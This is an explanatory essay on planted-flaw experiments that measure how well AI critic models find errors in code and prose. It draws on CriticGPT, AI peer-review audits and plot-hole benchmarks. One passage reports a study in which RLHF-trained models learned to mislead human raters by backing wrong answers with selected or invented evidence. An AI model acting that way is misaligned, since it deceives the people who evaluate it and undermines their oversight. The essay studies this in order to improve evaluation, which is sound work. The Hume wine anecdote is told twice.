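# Planted-flaw experiments for measuring critic models on open-ended text

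## What planted flaws are for

A planted-flaw experiment measures how well a language model, called the critic, finds faults in a piece of writing. The experimenter deliberately puts an error into a text, records it, and asks the critic to write comments pointing out the text's faults. The experimenter then checks whether any of the comments identifies the planted error.

A small invented case has all the parts. A local newspaper reports:

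> On Tuesday the town council voted seven to two to keep the Marsh Lane library open until March, while it asks the county for money to repair the roof. The library's manager had expected it to close before Christmas.

The experimenter takes an accurate summary of this item and changes one word, "March", to "May":

> The council has voted to keep the Marsh Lane library open until May while it seeks county money for the roof. The manager had expected the library to close before Christmas.

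Two critics review the summary with the article beside them. The first writes: "According to the article, the library stays open until March, not May." The second writes: "The summary leaves out the seven-to-two vote. It also claims that the manager expected the library to close, which nothing in the article supports. The last sentence is weak."

The second critique is longer and sounds just as careful, but its remark about the manager is false. It also misses the wrong date, the only error that could lead a reader to arrive in April and find the door locked. Someone who hadn't read the article would have trouble choosing between the two critiques, but the experimenter only needs to check whether each one catches the date error.

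### Why developers want critics

Developers train language models partly on people's judgments of their answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method, people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model to produce answers that score well. An error that the raters overlook doesn't lower an answer's score. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a worse possibility, in which training favours answers that look good to raters but are wrong in ways they reliably fail to notice.

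Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* and found it. They trained a model to answer questions about long passages and gave people three minutes to judge each answer. Among questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, people accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before and 65.1% after, while the model's accuracy barely changed. The trained model tended to support its wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. It had only seven billion parameters, which is very small by present standards, and readers with more time would presumably have caught more errors. But Wen and colleagues describe people working under time pressure as the typical source of ratings, so the three-minute limit is hard to dismiss as artificial.

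People miss errors even when they can look things up. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had raters judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Individual raters who could search the web but had no AI help were right 75.1% of the time. A model built to check facts with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time.

Checking model outputs is getting harder. Errors in ChatGPT's answers grow subtler as the model improves, according to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024). Shi, Christ and colleagues add in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) that outputs get longer and more complex with each generation of models. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues argue for automated review because coding systems produce more than people can check thoroughly.

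The hope is that a critic makes up some of the difference. When Saunders and colleagues gave people model-written critiques of model-written summaries, they found something to criticise in 78% of the summaries, against 54% without help, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, ran a later critic over ChatGPT training answers that one person had already rated flawless. Where the critic claimed a problem, a reviewer who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second reviewers marked flawless-rated answers down only 6% of the time. (The two percentages are not quite like for like, since the 24% comes only from answers that the critic had singled out.)

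AI help can also make raters less accurate. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), recommends showing raters model-generated critiques but warns that a persuasive explanation may teach them to defer to the model. Jain and colleagues found a similar effect. When the fact-checking model's verdict was wrong, raters who saw the verdict and its reasoning did worse than unaided raters, while raters who saw only the search results and quoted evidence did not. More recently, Shi and colleagues collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 safety-related questions. On questions that the AI model got wrong, groups of three raters answered correctly 36.7% of the time unaided and 20.6% of the time when the model offered them three candidate answers with reasons. This doesn't show that critics mislead people, because candidate answers are not critiques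 and the comparison was observational. It does suggest that developers should find out how often a critic is right before showing its critiques to raters.

### Why critiques are hard to grade

The 78% and the 24% both depend on people agreeing with a critique, which is weak evidence that the critique is right. Saunders and colleagues raised this objection to their own result. Counting accepted comments doesn't distinguish a rater who recognised a real fault in a poor summary from one who marked down a good summary because the comment sounded plausible.

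Critiques are hard to judge partly because they are free text and can make any claim about anything. Checking some claims takes knowledge that the rater lacks. McAleese and colleagues worried that their reviewers would struggle with obscure claims and be swayed by a critique's style. Omissions are even harder to judge, because identifying what a critic missed requires knowing everything that is wrong with the text, and anyone who knew that would have little need for the critic. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) likewise complain that real scientific papers have no answer key showing which of a reviewer's comments are correct.

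Planting a flaw in a text means that one correct criticism is known in advance. Raters can then check whether a critique points out, for example, that the date should be March, rather than judge whether the critique is good overall. They don't need to be experts on the text's subject to do this. McAleese and colleagues found that their raters agreed with one another considerably more on this kind of question than on whether a critique was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. However, a critic that reports the planted flaw may still have missed others in the text.

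### The four steps

Every experiment of this kind goes through the same sequence.

1. Choose the flaws: what sort of error, how serious, how hard to notice.
2. Insert each one into a text, check that the text is now really wrong, and write a reference description, which is a short account of the planted flaw for use in scoring.
3. Have the critic review the altered text without telling it what changed.
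4. Score the critique. A matching judge, who may be a person or another model, compares the critique with the reference description and decides whether the critic reported the flaw. The share of planted flaws that the critic reports is its detection rate.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors involved mathematics, numbers, citations or general consistency, each at three levels of severity. For general consistency, a mild error might be a typo, and a blatant one an abstract that contradicts the body of the paper. A language model proposed the edits and a mechanical check removed the unsuitable ones, which left 357 errors. Twelve reviewing systems read the altered papers. Three models, each from a different company, then voted on whether each review had reported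 each error.

Planting flaws lets researchers compare critic models by the share of errors each one catches. When Zubeldia and colleagues used a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors planted in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. To make the same comparison on unaltered papers, someone would first have had to work out what was wrong with each one.

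The early steps are easy to get wrong. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had to redo the first batch because the errors were too basic to separate good models from better ones. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of the errors they had inserted into papers and judged 33 of them valid. Two were not errors, and the other five were debatable. Invalid errors distort the score because a critic loses a point for correctly passing over them.

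### The rest of the critique

Most of a critic's comments will be about something other than the planted flaw. In Litvak's test, the best system, a version of GPT-5.5, made 512 comments and caught 71 of the 100 planted errors. Litvak did not assess the remaining comments, and the papers had problems of their own, so nobody knows how many of those comments were correct.

Some of those comments may concern natural flaws, which are errors that the text's author, human or model, made without being asked to. For example, a model summarising the library story might write that the council agreed to pay for the roof, when the council only asked the county for money. A false alarm is a comment that reports a fault the text does not have, like the second critic's claim that the article never mentions the manager's expectation. McAleese and colleagues call this a "hallucinated bug". A nitpick is a comment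 that is true but too minor to matter, such as one about the missing vote count in a two-sentence summary.

To count false alarms, the experimenter needs a clean control, which is the same or a similar text with no planted flaw. Here, that is the summary with "March" put back. If the critic still flags the date, it has raised a false alarm.

Without controls, a critic can raise its detection rate just by complaining more. A critic that queried every word of the library summary would catch "May". McAleese and colleagues found that models which invented bugs more often also caught more of the real ones, and Litvak noticed that the more successful systems generally made more comments. More comments don't always catch more errors, though. Another configuration of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on the same ten papers and caught 66 errors, five fewer than the version that made 512. But Litvak didn't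 measure false alarms, so we don't know how much wasted reading came with the extra catches.

A clean control has no planted flaws, but a published paper still has natural ones, so a critic that objects to an unaltered copy may well be right. Zubeldia and colleagues therefore put the clear-cut objections to their clean copies through further checks, such as running code on numerical claims, and sorted them into confirmed problems, false positives and ambiguous cases. The false-positive rate was below 10% for most of the twelve systems.

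### Objective flaws and faults of taste

The second critic's last remark, that the final sentence falls flat, is hard to classify as either true or a false alarm.

An objective flaw, such as the wrong date, is a fault that informed readers can confirm against the text, its source or its instructions. A fault of taste is a weakness, such as dullness or a false tone, on which competent readers can disagree without any of them being wrong. One editor would cut the sentence about the manager, and another would keep it as the only human touch in the item. If an experimenter made a sentence dull on purpose and recorded "this sentence is dull" as the reference description, that description would be the experimenter's opinion. If the critic then didn't flag the sentence, the experimenter couldn't tell whether it had missed the dullness or the sentence was fine by other standards.

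Experimenters have mostly planted objective flaws. Zubeldia and colleagues limit themselves to objective errors that a reviewer can locate in the paper, and leave out significance, novelty and overall quality because these are harder to quantify. McAleese and colleagues, whose experiment on computer code made the method well known, chose code partly because judgements about it are less subjective than judgements about open-ended conversation. Their stated goal, though, was a method for long, open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer. Saunders and colleagues had tried something similar on deliberately misleading summaries two years before McAleese and colleagues.

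The method is best known from code, and how well it carries over to prose depends on the kind of flaw. It works easily for the library summary, since anyone with the article can check the date. A contradiction between two chapters of a novel takes longer to find, but a reader can confirm it by turning back. A weak argument in an essay is more doubtful, because the experimenter who planted it and a critic that defends it could both have good reasons for their view. When a story is merely dull, there may be no specific flaw to plant.

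## How the code-tampering study measured critics

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI paid programmers to plant bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, then measured how many of those bugs models and people could find. They compared CriticGPT, a critic they had trained for the study, with ordinary ChatGPT prompted to write critiques and with paid human code reviewers.

The study's results are a poor guide to what critics can do today, but its procedure has dated much less. OpenAI built CriticGPT from the GPT-4 family. According to Engadget's *OpenAI prepares to send GPT-4 out to pasture*, OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o in ChatGPT at the end of April 2025. It then retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Trębacz and colleagues, who later built OpenAI's code reviewer, write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was meant for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment.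 Their reviewer can search a whole code base and run the code, while CriticGPT was given one short snippet.

Jan Leike, who co-wrote the study, had outlined the idea sixteen months earlier in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023). He wanted test tasks that come from real use, that people can't judge reliably without help, and that have a known right answer. These requirements conflict, because if people can't judge an answer, it's unclear who could supply the right one. He proposed taking a real answer and making it worse on purpose. An evaluator would then see either the original or the worsened version, chosen at random, and try to find the flaw with or without AI help.

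### Planting the bugs

McAleese and colleagues started with questions and answers from the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They kept answers in which at least half the lines were Python and cut each one down to its largest block of code. The tampered answers in the training data averaged only 396 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers edited the code to add subtle bugs. For each bug, they wrote a reference description as if they had just caught the bug while reviewing someone else's code.

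One of the study's sample tasks shows the kind of bug that would suit planting. It asks for a function that opens a file only if the file is inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution checked whether the file's full path started with "/safedir". This plausible-looking check would also let the function open files in a folder named "/safedir-old", whose path starts the same way. CriticGPT quoted the line and pointed out that similarly named folders would pass the check. ChatGPT made this mistake unprompted, but a contractor could have planted the same bug by replacing a correct check with this one. The reference description would then have been much like CriticGPT's comment.

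CriticGPT also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, which might not suit someone who wanted to write to them, though the task hadn't mentioned writing. McAleese and colleagues concede that the critic overstated how serious its other criticisms of this code were.

ChatGPT's code already had bugs, but the team inserted more instead of asking people which critiques of unaltered answers they preferred. They did this partly because free-form critiques are hard to grade. Raters are swayed by style, struggle to check obscure claims and easily overlook omissions. Many unaltered answers also have no severe bug, and critiques of those answers do less to improve a critic.

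Tampered ChatGPT answers are still mostly ChatGPT's code, so they are closer to what the critic would have to review in practice than the existing collections of buggy programs the researchers could have used instead.

### What the one-in-three check selects

Contractors tended to need encouragement to make their bugs subtle, so the team gave them access to a critic and asked them to confirm that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. The team didn't strictly enforce this rule, but found that it made the bugs noticeably harder for both themselves and the critics to spot.

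Suppose the critic finds a certain bug with probability *p* in each review, and the three reviews are independent. The bug fails the check only if the critic finds it all three times, which happens with probability *p*³, so it passes with probability 1 − *p*³.

| Chance that the critic finds the bug in one attempt | Chance that the bug passes the check |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.49 |
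| 0.95 | 0.14 |

The check removes most of the bugs that the critic almost always finds and keeps nearly all the others. It is much less strict than requiring the critic to miss the bug all three times, a rule that only 1 in 8 bugs would pass at *p* = 0.5.

Even a mild check biases the set against the critic that contractors used to build it. If they draft bugs with values of *p* spread evenly between 0 and 1, the critic would catch 50% of the drafts but only 40% of the bugs that pass, since (1/2 − 1/5) ÷ (1 − 1/4) = 0.4. A second critic that also catches 50% of the drafts but finds different bugs easy would still catch 50% of those that pass, because the check didn't select for bugs it misses. The two critics would then score ten points apart despite being equally good. If both critics instead struggle with the same bugs, both fall to 40% and the comparison stays fair. Real pairs of critics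 presumably fall in between.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect on older tests of language understanding. They used 18 models in turn to filter out easy questions, then ranked all 18 on the remaining questions. Stronger filters generally made the tests harder for every model. But a model usually fell several places in the ranking, and never rose, when the filter used the same underlying model.

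They also looked at tests that people had written to fool a particular model, which is closer to what the contractors did. In two rounds where the writers had targeted RoBERTa-Large, most models did no better than guessing, and RoBERTa-Large did markedly worse. The models were small by present standards, and this second comparison covers only two target models. I would not assume the size of the effect carries over, but there is little reason to expect the direction to change.

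Phang and colleagues advise researchers to test a wide range of models and not to measure a test's difficulty with the model that helped build it.

McAleese and colleagues twice changed the critic that contractors were trying to beat. Contractors wrote many of the bugs against ChatGPT and many against an early CriticGPT, and the study later compared versions of these two models. The check could have favoured either one, depending on which critic the contractors had been trying to beat. The comparison with human reviewers is safer because nobody discarded bugs for being easy for people, so the check could only have lowered the models' scores relative to the reviewers'.

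A critic's miss is also poor evidence that a bug is real. If an edit doesn't break the code, a good critic will ignore it, and the edit will pass the check. Phang and colleagues found a related problem in their filtered tests, which had a larger share of questions whose answers human annotators had disagreed about. Someone has to confirm that a flaw exists before a critic's miss can count as evidence that the flaw is subtle.

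### Rating the critiques

The contractor who had planted a bug then rated critiques of the altered code. OpenAI explains that this person could easily tell whether a critique had caught it. Each contractor saw four critiques side by side without being told who or what had written them, and answered these questions on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "unsure":

- Does the critique point out the particular problem in the reference description?
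- Does it miss any clear and severe problems?
- Does it contain at least one nitpick?
- Does it contain at least one fake problem?

Contractors also rated how concise the critique was and how good it was compared with the other three. They had to explain their ratings in writing, and more experienced reviewers checked a sample of the work.

During training data collection, one of the four critiques was the contractor's own description of the bug. Contractors tended to rate their own critiques higher than independent raters did, though they occasionally judged a model's critique more helpful. In the evaluation, nobody rated their own critiques.

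People use rating scales differently, and the team found ratings more consistent within one set of four critiques shown together than across the whole study. They therefore counted how often each critic beat each other critic, and summarised the results as Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. A critic with score *A* beats a critic with score *B* with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)), so a critic that beats another in 80% of comparisons is about 240 points ahead of it.

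Raters could use the reference description only to check whether a critic had found the planted bug. They had to judge for themselves whether a comment raised a fake problem or a nitpick. Every answer in the main evaluation contained a known bug, so it could not measure how often a critic objected to correct code.

### What the critics caught

ChatGPT and CriticGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers, even though the reviewers could run the code and look things up. The reviewers had a self-reported median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique.

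McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to see why they fell short. The main reason was that people made fewer comments, followed by gaps in knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and then the difficulty of the bugs. They also say that some people could surely outperform the models. The study compared the models with the contractors OpenAI was using, which is a lower bar than the best available programmers.

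Raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the detection result, since the authors' own case for tampering begins with the warning that style affects preferences. (On bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.)

The team trained models of several sizes as critics with RLHF, using contractors' ratings of critiques. At a given size, the trained critic missed substantially fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT. Larger models also missed fewer bugs, and the team estimated that an ordinary ChatGPT would need about 30 times the pre-training compute to match the trained critic. Pre-training compute is the computation spent on a model's initial training on large amounts of text.

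The team calls this a naive extrapolation, and it applies only to bugs of this kind. The team had trained CriticGPT, but not ChatGPT, on bugs that contractors planted in the same way as the test bugs. Still, CriticGPT's advantage didn't come from more training compute, because the team used less compute to fine-tune it than OpenAI had used on ChatGPT.

### Trading missed bugs against false alarms

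The models' longer critiques helped them in the comparison with people, but greater length also brought more nitpicks and false alarms. McAleese and colleagues compare this to the trade-off between recall, the share of bugs a critic catches, and precision, the share of its claims that are correct.

The researchers didn't know which balance was best for training ChatGPT. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of ratings with each version of the critic, train a model on each set and compare the results, which was too expensive.

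Trębacz and colleagues later wrote that a comment is worth showing if the expected benefit of a correct one exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected harm from a false alarm. As an invented example, suppose a correct comment saves a programmer 30 minutes, checking any comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is then worth showing only if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being right. For a reviewer that programmers use every day, Trębacz and colleagues accepted some missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a noisy tool. For automatic checks during a model's training, they prefer to catch as many errors as possible.

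CriticGPT's balance was adjustable. It wrote critiques in a fixed format, quoting a piece of code and then commenting on it, and the team used this format to control how many comments it made. They relied on the reward model, the second model in RLHF, which had learned to predict how highly contractors would rate a critique. The method, which they call Force Sampling Beam Search, works as follows:

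1. Start a critique with the marker that opens a quotation. The model now has to pick a piece of code and comment on it. Generate four versions.
2. Score the versions with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the ending of each and add the marker again, so that the model has to find something else to criticise. Generate four continuations of each.
4. Repeat the scoring and continuing until there have been four rounds. The first round produces four critiques and each later round produces eight, which makes 28.
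5. Give each of the 28 a final score, equal to its reward-model score plus a bonus for every passage it quotes. Choose the highest.

A larger bonus favors critiques with more comments. If one critique has two comments and a reward-model score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4, a bonus of 0.1 per comment brings their totals to 1.2 and 0.9, so the shorter critique ranks first. Raising the bonus to 0.3 brings the totals to 1.6 and 1.9, so the longer one ranks first. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which gave CriticGPT an average of two, three, four or five comments per critique, and used the four-comment setting for most of their results.

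A model that has to quote another passage will comment on it whether or not anything is wrong there. The method therefore depends on the reward model to give bad comments lower scores, and on the critic that writes them. The same search made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but they never reached high precision.

Even without copying the search, an experimenter can compare two critics more easily by running each at several settings and looking at its false alarms as well as the flaws it catches.

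### Whether the tampering helped

Raters agreed with each other more on the question about the planted bug than on any other question on the form. McAleese and colleagues attribute this to the question being more objective.

A known bug also seemed to help raters judge the overall quality of critiques. When two contractors compared the same pair of critiques of ordinary, low-rated ChatGPT code, they often disagreed about which was better. Agreement improved significantly when the code contained an inserted bug and the raters had its description. The result doesn't show how much the bug and the description each contributed, because both were introduced at once. Raters who agree can also both be wrong, for example if the description they read is mistaken.

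The team also trained critics without any tampered code. These did much worse, both on inserted bugs and on ChatGPT's own bugs. The team suspects that disagreements among the raters caused this, because a reward model can't learn much from inconsistent ratings. This evidence is weaker than the rest because GPT-4 did the scoring and the team didn't follow up with human raters.

The amount of data may have mattered too. McAleese and colleagues say the large majority of their training data came from tampering, but their published totals and averages imply about 7,300 tampered answers and 5,700 unaltered ones. Either way, removing the tampered answers would have cut the training data by more than half, unless the team replaced them.

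The results could also mislead if a critic learned to look for edits instead of bugs. An edit can leave traces, such as a variable name that doesn't fit the rest of the code. When an audience member raised this worry at Leike's talk, Leike agreed that removing such clues could be difficult and said it was an open question how much they would matter in practice.

McAleese and colleagues checked for obvious traces of tampering by training classifiers, models that estimate whether someone has tampered with a piece of code. Small classifiers did poorly, even with a large amount of extra good and bad code added to their training. Larger ones did steadily better. If the contractors had left a crude trace, a small classifier would probably have found it.

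Larger classifiers may have improved because they understood the bugs or because they noticed fainter traces of editing, and the test can't separate these explanations. It would help if contractors also changed some code without breaking it. If the critic objected to those changes too, the experimenter would know that it was reacting to the editing.

The classifiers' performance was a poor predictor of the critics' performance. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. One kind of model may catch a bug that another kind misses, even when both come from the same family.

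### Why they chose code

OpenAI had two reasons for working on code that had little to do with measurement. It hoped to build an AI system that could do alignment research, much of which would involve programming, and less buggy code would be useful immediately.

The team also chose code because judgements about it are less subjective, which they call "crisp" evaluation. Anyone who doubts CriticGPT's comment about the "/safedir" function can create a folder called "/safedir-old", run the function and see whether it opens a file there. The team also used only short pieces of code and bugs that a reviewer could point to in one place. Even then, they claim only that code makes the judgement "(somewhat) easier".

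## Which faults in prose can be planted

Some faults in prose are easy to confirm, such as the wrong date in the library summary. Others are harder to confirm because they depend on how a sentence sounds to the reader, and an essay can't be run like code to see whether it works.

A fault is suitable for planting if it meets four conditions:

1. The experimenter can state it in a sentence.
2. Informed readers agree that it is a fault.
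3. A limited edit creates it.
4. Undoing the edit removes it.

The sentence stating the planted flaw becomes the reference description, so it has to be precise enough for a judge to match against a critic's complaints. "The essay gives May, but the article gives March" matches only one complaint. If the description were "The essay is thin", a critic could get credit for almost any unfavourable remark.

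Informed readers are people who know the kind of writing and have what they need to check it, such as the source or the assignment. They should form their views separately and before they see the reference description, because otherwise some of them will accept the description as given.

If an edit is limited, the experimenter's record can list every fault it introduced. Someone who rewrites half an essay to weaken its argument will probably introduce other, unrecorded faults, and a critic will get no credit for reporting them.

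The last condition requires that the original text not already have the fault, because undoing an edit always restores the original. An essay full of clichés, for example, is a poor clean control for an experiment that adds another.

### Eleven faults in one essay

Suppose the assignment is to write at most 150 words for the town newspaper, arguing that the county should pay for the Marsh Lane library's new roof. The writer must use the newspaper article and a fact sheet about the library, answer one objection, and not address the reader as "you". This invented essay does all of that:

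> The Marsh Lane library will stay open until March while the council asks the county for money to repair the roof. The county should pay. About forty people use the reading room on winter Saturdays, some of them because it is warm. The next library is six miles away, and no bus goes there at weekends. Some residents object that anyone can now borrow books online. Many people can, but a download doesn't help a boy who does his homework at Marsh Lane because four other people need the kitchen table. The roof leaks in two places, and a builder could mend it in two weekends. If the library closes, the staff will find other jobs and the books will go to other towns, and repairing the roof later won't bring them back.

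The table lists eleven ways to spoil it. The entries under "Agreement" are guesses, which an experimenter would have to test.

| Fault | Edit | Clear statement | Agreement | Limited edit | Clean undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | "March" becomes "May" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contradicted source | "no bus goes there at weekends" becomes "a bus goes there every Saturday" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
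| Omitted required point | Cut the second paragraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Broken instruction | "Some residents object" becomes "You may object" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-contradiction | Add "when the library is closed" after "in two weekends" | Yes | Nearly always | Yes | Yes |
| Weak inference | Add "which proves that they can't afford to heat their homes" after "because it is warm" | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
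| Poor order | Move the first two sentences to the end | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Cliché | Add "The library is the beating heart of our community" before "The county should pay" | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Flat rhythm | Split the last sentence into four short ones | Roughly | Doubtful | Yes | Perhaps |
| False tone | "a boy" becomes "a brave little boy with big dreams" | Roughly | Often | Yes | Yes |
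| Nothing to say | Replace the visitors, the bus and the boy with praise of libraries in general | Vaguely | Probably | No | Only by restoring most of the essay |

(Each addition also has to keep the essay under 150 words, or it plants a second fault.)

Leaving out the point about online borrowing is an objective flaw only because the assignment asks for that point. Someone who read the shortened essay without the assignment wouldn't notice that a paragraph was missing and would find no wrong words to quote.

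The weak inference is a little less certain to count as a fault. People who go to the library for warmth may have heating at home and not want to pay for it, so their visits don't prove that they can't afford it. Most careful readers would object to "proves", but an editor used to opinion columns might let it pass. The experimenter can make the fault harder to excuse by choosing an inference that clashes with the stated facts, such as "about forty people use the reading room, so most of the town depends on it".

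Changes in sentence order are harder to classify as faults. If the essay's first two sentences were moved to the end, it would open on forty people in a warm room, and some editors would call that an improvement. Far more would agree that it was a fault to put the sentence about the boy before the objection about online borrowing, because readers would get the answer before the objection.

Splitting the last sentence gives "The library may close. The staff will then find other jobs. The books will go to other towns. A new roof won't bring them back." Some readers will find this monotonous and others forceful. The original also has several short sentences in a row, so a critic that complained about the original's rhythm might be right.

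Most of the doubtful faults are easy to create and undo, and are doubtful only because experienced readers don't agree enough about them. Those readers might agree more readily that a writer has nothing to say than about the rhythm of one sentence, but a small edit can't create that fault, and a critic could describe it in too many ways for a matching judge to recognise them all.

### Contradictions also depend on readers

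How far a reader can confirm a contradiction from the text alone depends on the contradiction. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025) planted plot holes in short stories to test language models. They defined these as continuity errors, in which a story contradicts something it has already established. They think this definition covers some other kinds of plot hole, such as a character who acts against their established nature.

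Take all the statements that are true in a story and set one of them aside. If the remaining statements imply that it is false, it is a continuity error. With *F* for the whole set and *e* for the statement set aside, the condition is:

*F* without *e* ⇒ not *e*

In the essay, *e* could be the planted claim that the library is closed at weekends. This claim is an error because, elsewhere in the essay, about forty people use the reading room on winter Saturdays.

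The definition applies equally well if we set aside the Saturday visitors instead, because the claim that the library is closed implies that there are none. We can therefore use it to detect a contradiction between two statements, but not to decide which one is wrong. Only the experimenter's record shows which statement was planted, and a critic that blames the other one has still found the fault.

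Standard logic causes a further problem, because contradictory statements imply every other statement, true or false. One clash about Saturdays would therefore make everything in the essay an error, including the leaking roof. Sclar and colleagues accept that this would be too harsh, since people can still follow a story in which a character's wound has moved. They leave the logical problem to the philosophers who have worked on it. In practice, people applying the definition use some common sense about which implications matter.

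A determined reader could also explain away the contradiction by supposing that the library closes at weekends only in summer, and that the builder would come then. Nothing in the essay rules this out, so the contradiction depends on an unstated assumption that the opening hours are the same all year.

The fuller version of the definition allows for assumptions like this. It adds *B*, the beliefs that a community of readers shares and that also hold in the story:

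*F* without *e*, together with *B* ⇒ not *e*

Sclar and colleagues use a theory by the philosopher David Lewis to decide which beliefs hold in a story. The Sherlock Holmes stories never mention that Holmes lives closer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo. But Baker Street, where he lives, is closer to Paddington on a real map, and the stories give no reason to think their London is laid out differently. The usual map counts as true in the stories because a world where they are true and London has that map is closer to what readers believe than one where they are true and the city has been rearranged.

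Most readers presumably expect a library to keep the same weekend hours all year, so for them the planted clause is an error. Readers in a town whose library closes on summer Saturdays might see nothing wrong.

Three of the plot holes that the researchers planted require different amounts of knowledge or judgment from the reader. In an Irish folk tale, the narrator mentions that some girls went out and that he did not see them again, but later the same girls follow him out of the house. The reader can find this contradiction from the text alone. A sketch of wartime refugees opens on a late October afternoon, and later the refugees walk under blooming branches. Here the reader needs to know when trees flower in Flanders. A retelling of the Arthurian legends introduces Sir Launcelot as gentle and glad of other knights' fame, then blames tension at court partly on his aloofness and pursuit of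 glory. A majority of the annotators accepted this as a real continuity error, but it arguably isn't one, because the tension comes "after long years" and Launcelot may have changed.

Well-known plot holes can be just as arguable. Sclar and colleagues cite *Citizen Kane*, in which Kane dies alone and reporters then try to find out what his last word meant. This seems to be a plot hole because people ordinarily assume that nobody hears the last words of someone who dies alone. But the butler later claims that he heard the word, so the film has an answer of sorts.

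Even a genuine contradiction may not matter. Literary theorists distinguish harmless plot holes from unbridgeable ones, which damage the plot. Dr Watson's war wound, which is in his arm in one Sherlock Holmes story and in his leg in another, is a harmless one. The list in *Finding Flawed Fictions* includes only one unbridgeable example, the wolf in "Little Red Riding Hood", who could have eaten the girl when they first met. Sclar and colleagues treat both kinds alike, which is reasonable for a test of reading, but a novelist who wants help with a draft may regard a comment about the wound as a nitpick. An experimenter testing critics for writers needs agreement on how serious a flaw is as well as on whether it exists.

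Readers also have to agree that the unaltered stories are sound. When models reported errors in some of these, the researchers asked people to check the complaints. A majority of the checkers upheld 8 of the 37 complaints from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4 of the 17 from o3-mini, both now old models. The researchers left those stories out of their final scores.

Many other complaints came from misreading the story. Models flagged a character's bluff as a contradiction, or magic in a fairy tale as a flaw. An informed reader therefore also needs to know the conventions of the genre.

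### Why plant faults of taste at all

If an experimenter plants only the faults in the first five or six rows of the table, a critic could catch every wrong date and contradiction and still praise "the beating heart of our community". Developers who chose critics only by their score on these faults would not know whether the critics could help anyone write better.

A cliché is also convenient to plant. Adding one takes a few seconds, the experimenter knows exactly where it is, and deleting it restores the original. Editors and writing teachers often cut phrases like this one, so most of them would plausibly prefer the essay without it. An experimenter would have to check this guess, which is only about one phrase in one essay.

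Asking editors whether clichés are bad is nearly useless, because the word already implies blame. David Hume observed in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that everybody condemned "fustian" (pompous writing) and affectation, but "when critics come to particulars, this seeming unanimity vanishes", because they had meant different things by the words. The experimenter has to ask editors whether a particular paragraph is worse with a particular phrase in it.

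Hume still thought that some people judge better than others, and he illustrated this with a story from *Don Quixote* that comes close to a planted-flaw experiment. Two men taste wine from a cask. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. The others laugh at both men. Then someone empties the cask and finds an old key at the bottom with a leather thong tied to it.

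In Hume's story, one man tastes leather in a cask of wine and another tastes iron, and both are proved right when the cask is emptied and a key on a leather thong is found at the bottom. The record of an edit can prove a critic right in the same way, though a judge would have some trouble matching either man's criticism to the flaw, since each found only half of it. Hume adds that their taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had emptied the cask, but harder to prove. A critic reviewing natural writing is in a similar position, because there is no record of a planted flaw to check its criticisms against.

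In writing, the general rules of art take the place of the key. These rules come from observing what pleases or displeases people when they meet it alone and in a strong dose. A person with a good palate can then detect the same thing in a small dose, mixed with much else. An experimenter could copy this procedure by first giving editors an essay containing six stock phrases. If the editors don't mind them, the phrases are not a fault for these readers, and there is no point in planting one. If they do mind, the experimenter could plant a single phrase and see which critics notice it.

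The procedure has a gap, because readers may hate six stock phrases and not be bothered by one. The experimenter would have to confirm separately that readers consider a single stock phrase a fault.

### The reference description as an opinion

Suppose the reference description is "the phrase 'beating heart of our community' is a cliché and weakens the paragraph". It is close to a fact that the phrase is a cliché, since anyone can find it in many other texts, but the claim that it weakens the paragraph is only the experimenter's opinion, as "this sentence is dull" would be. Similarly, the key in the cask proved that there was iron and leather in the wine, but everyone in the story assumed that wine is better without them.

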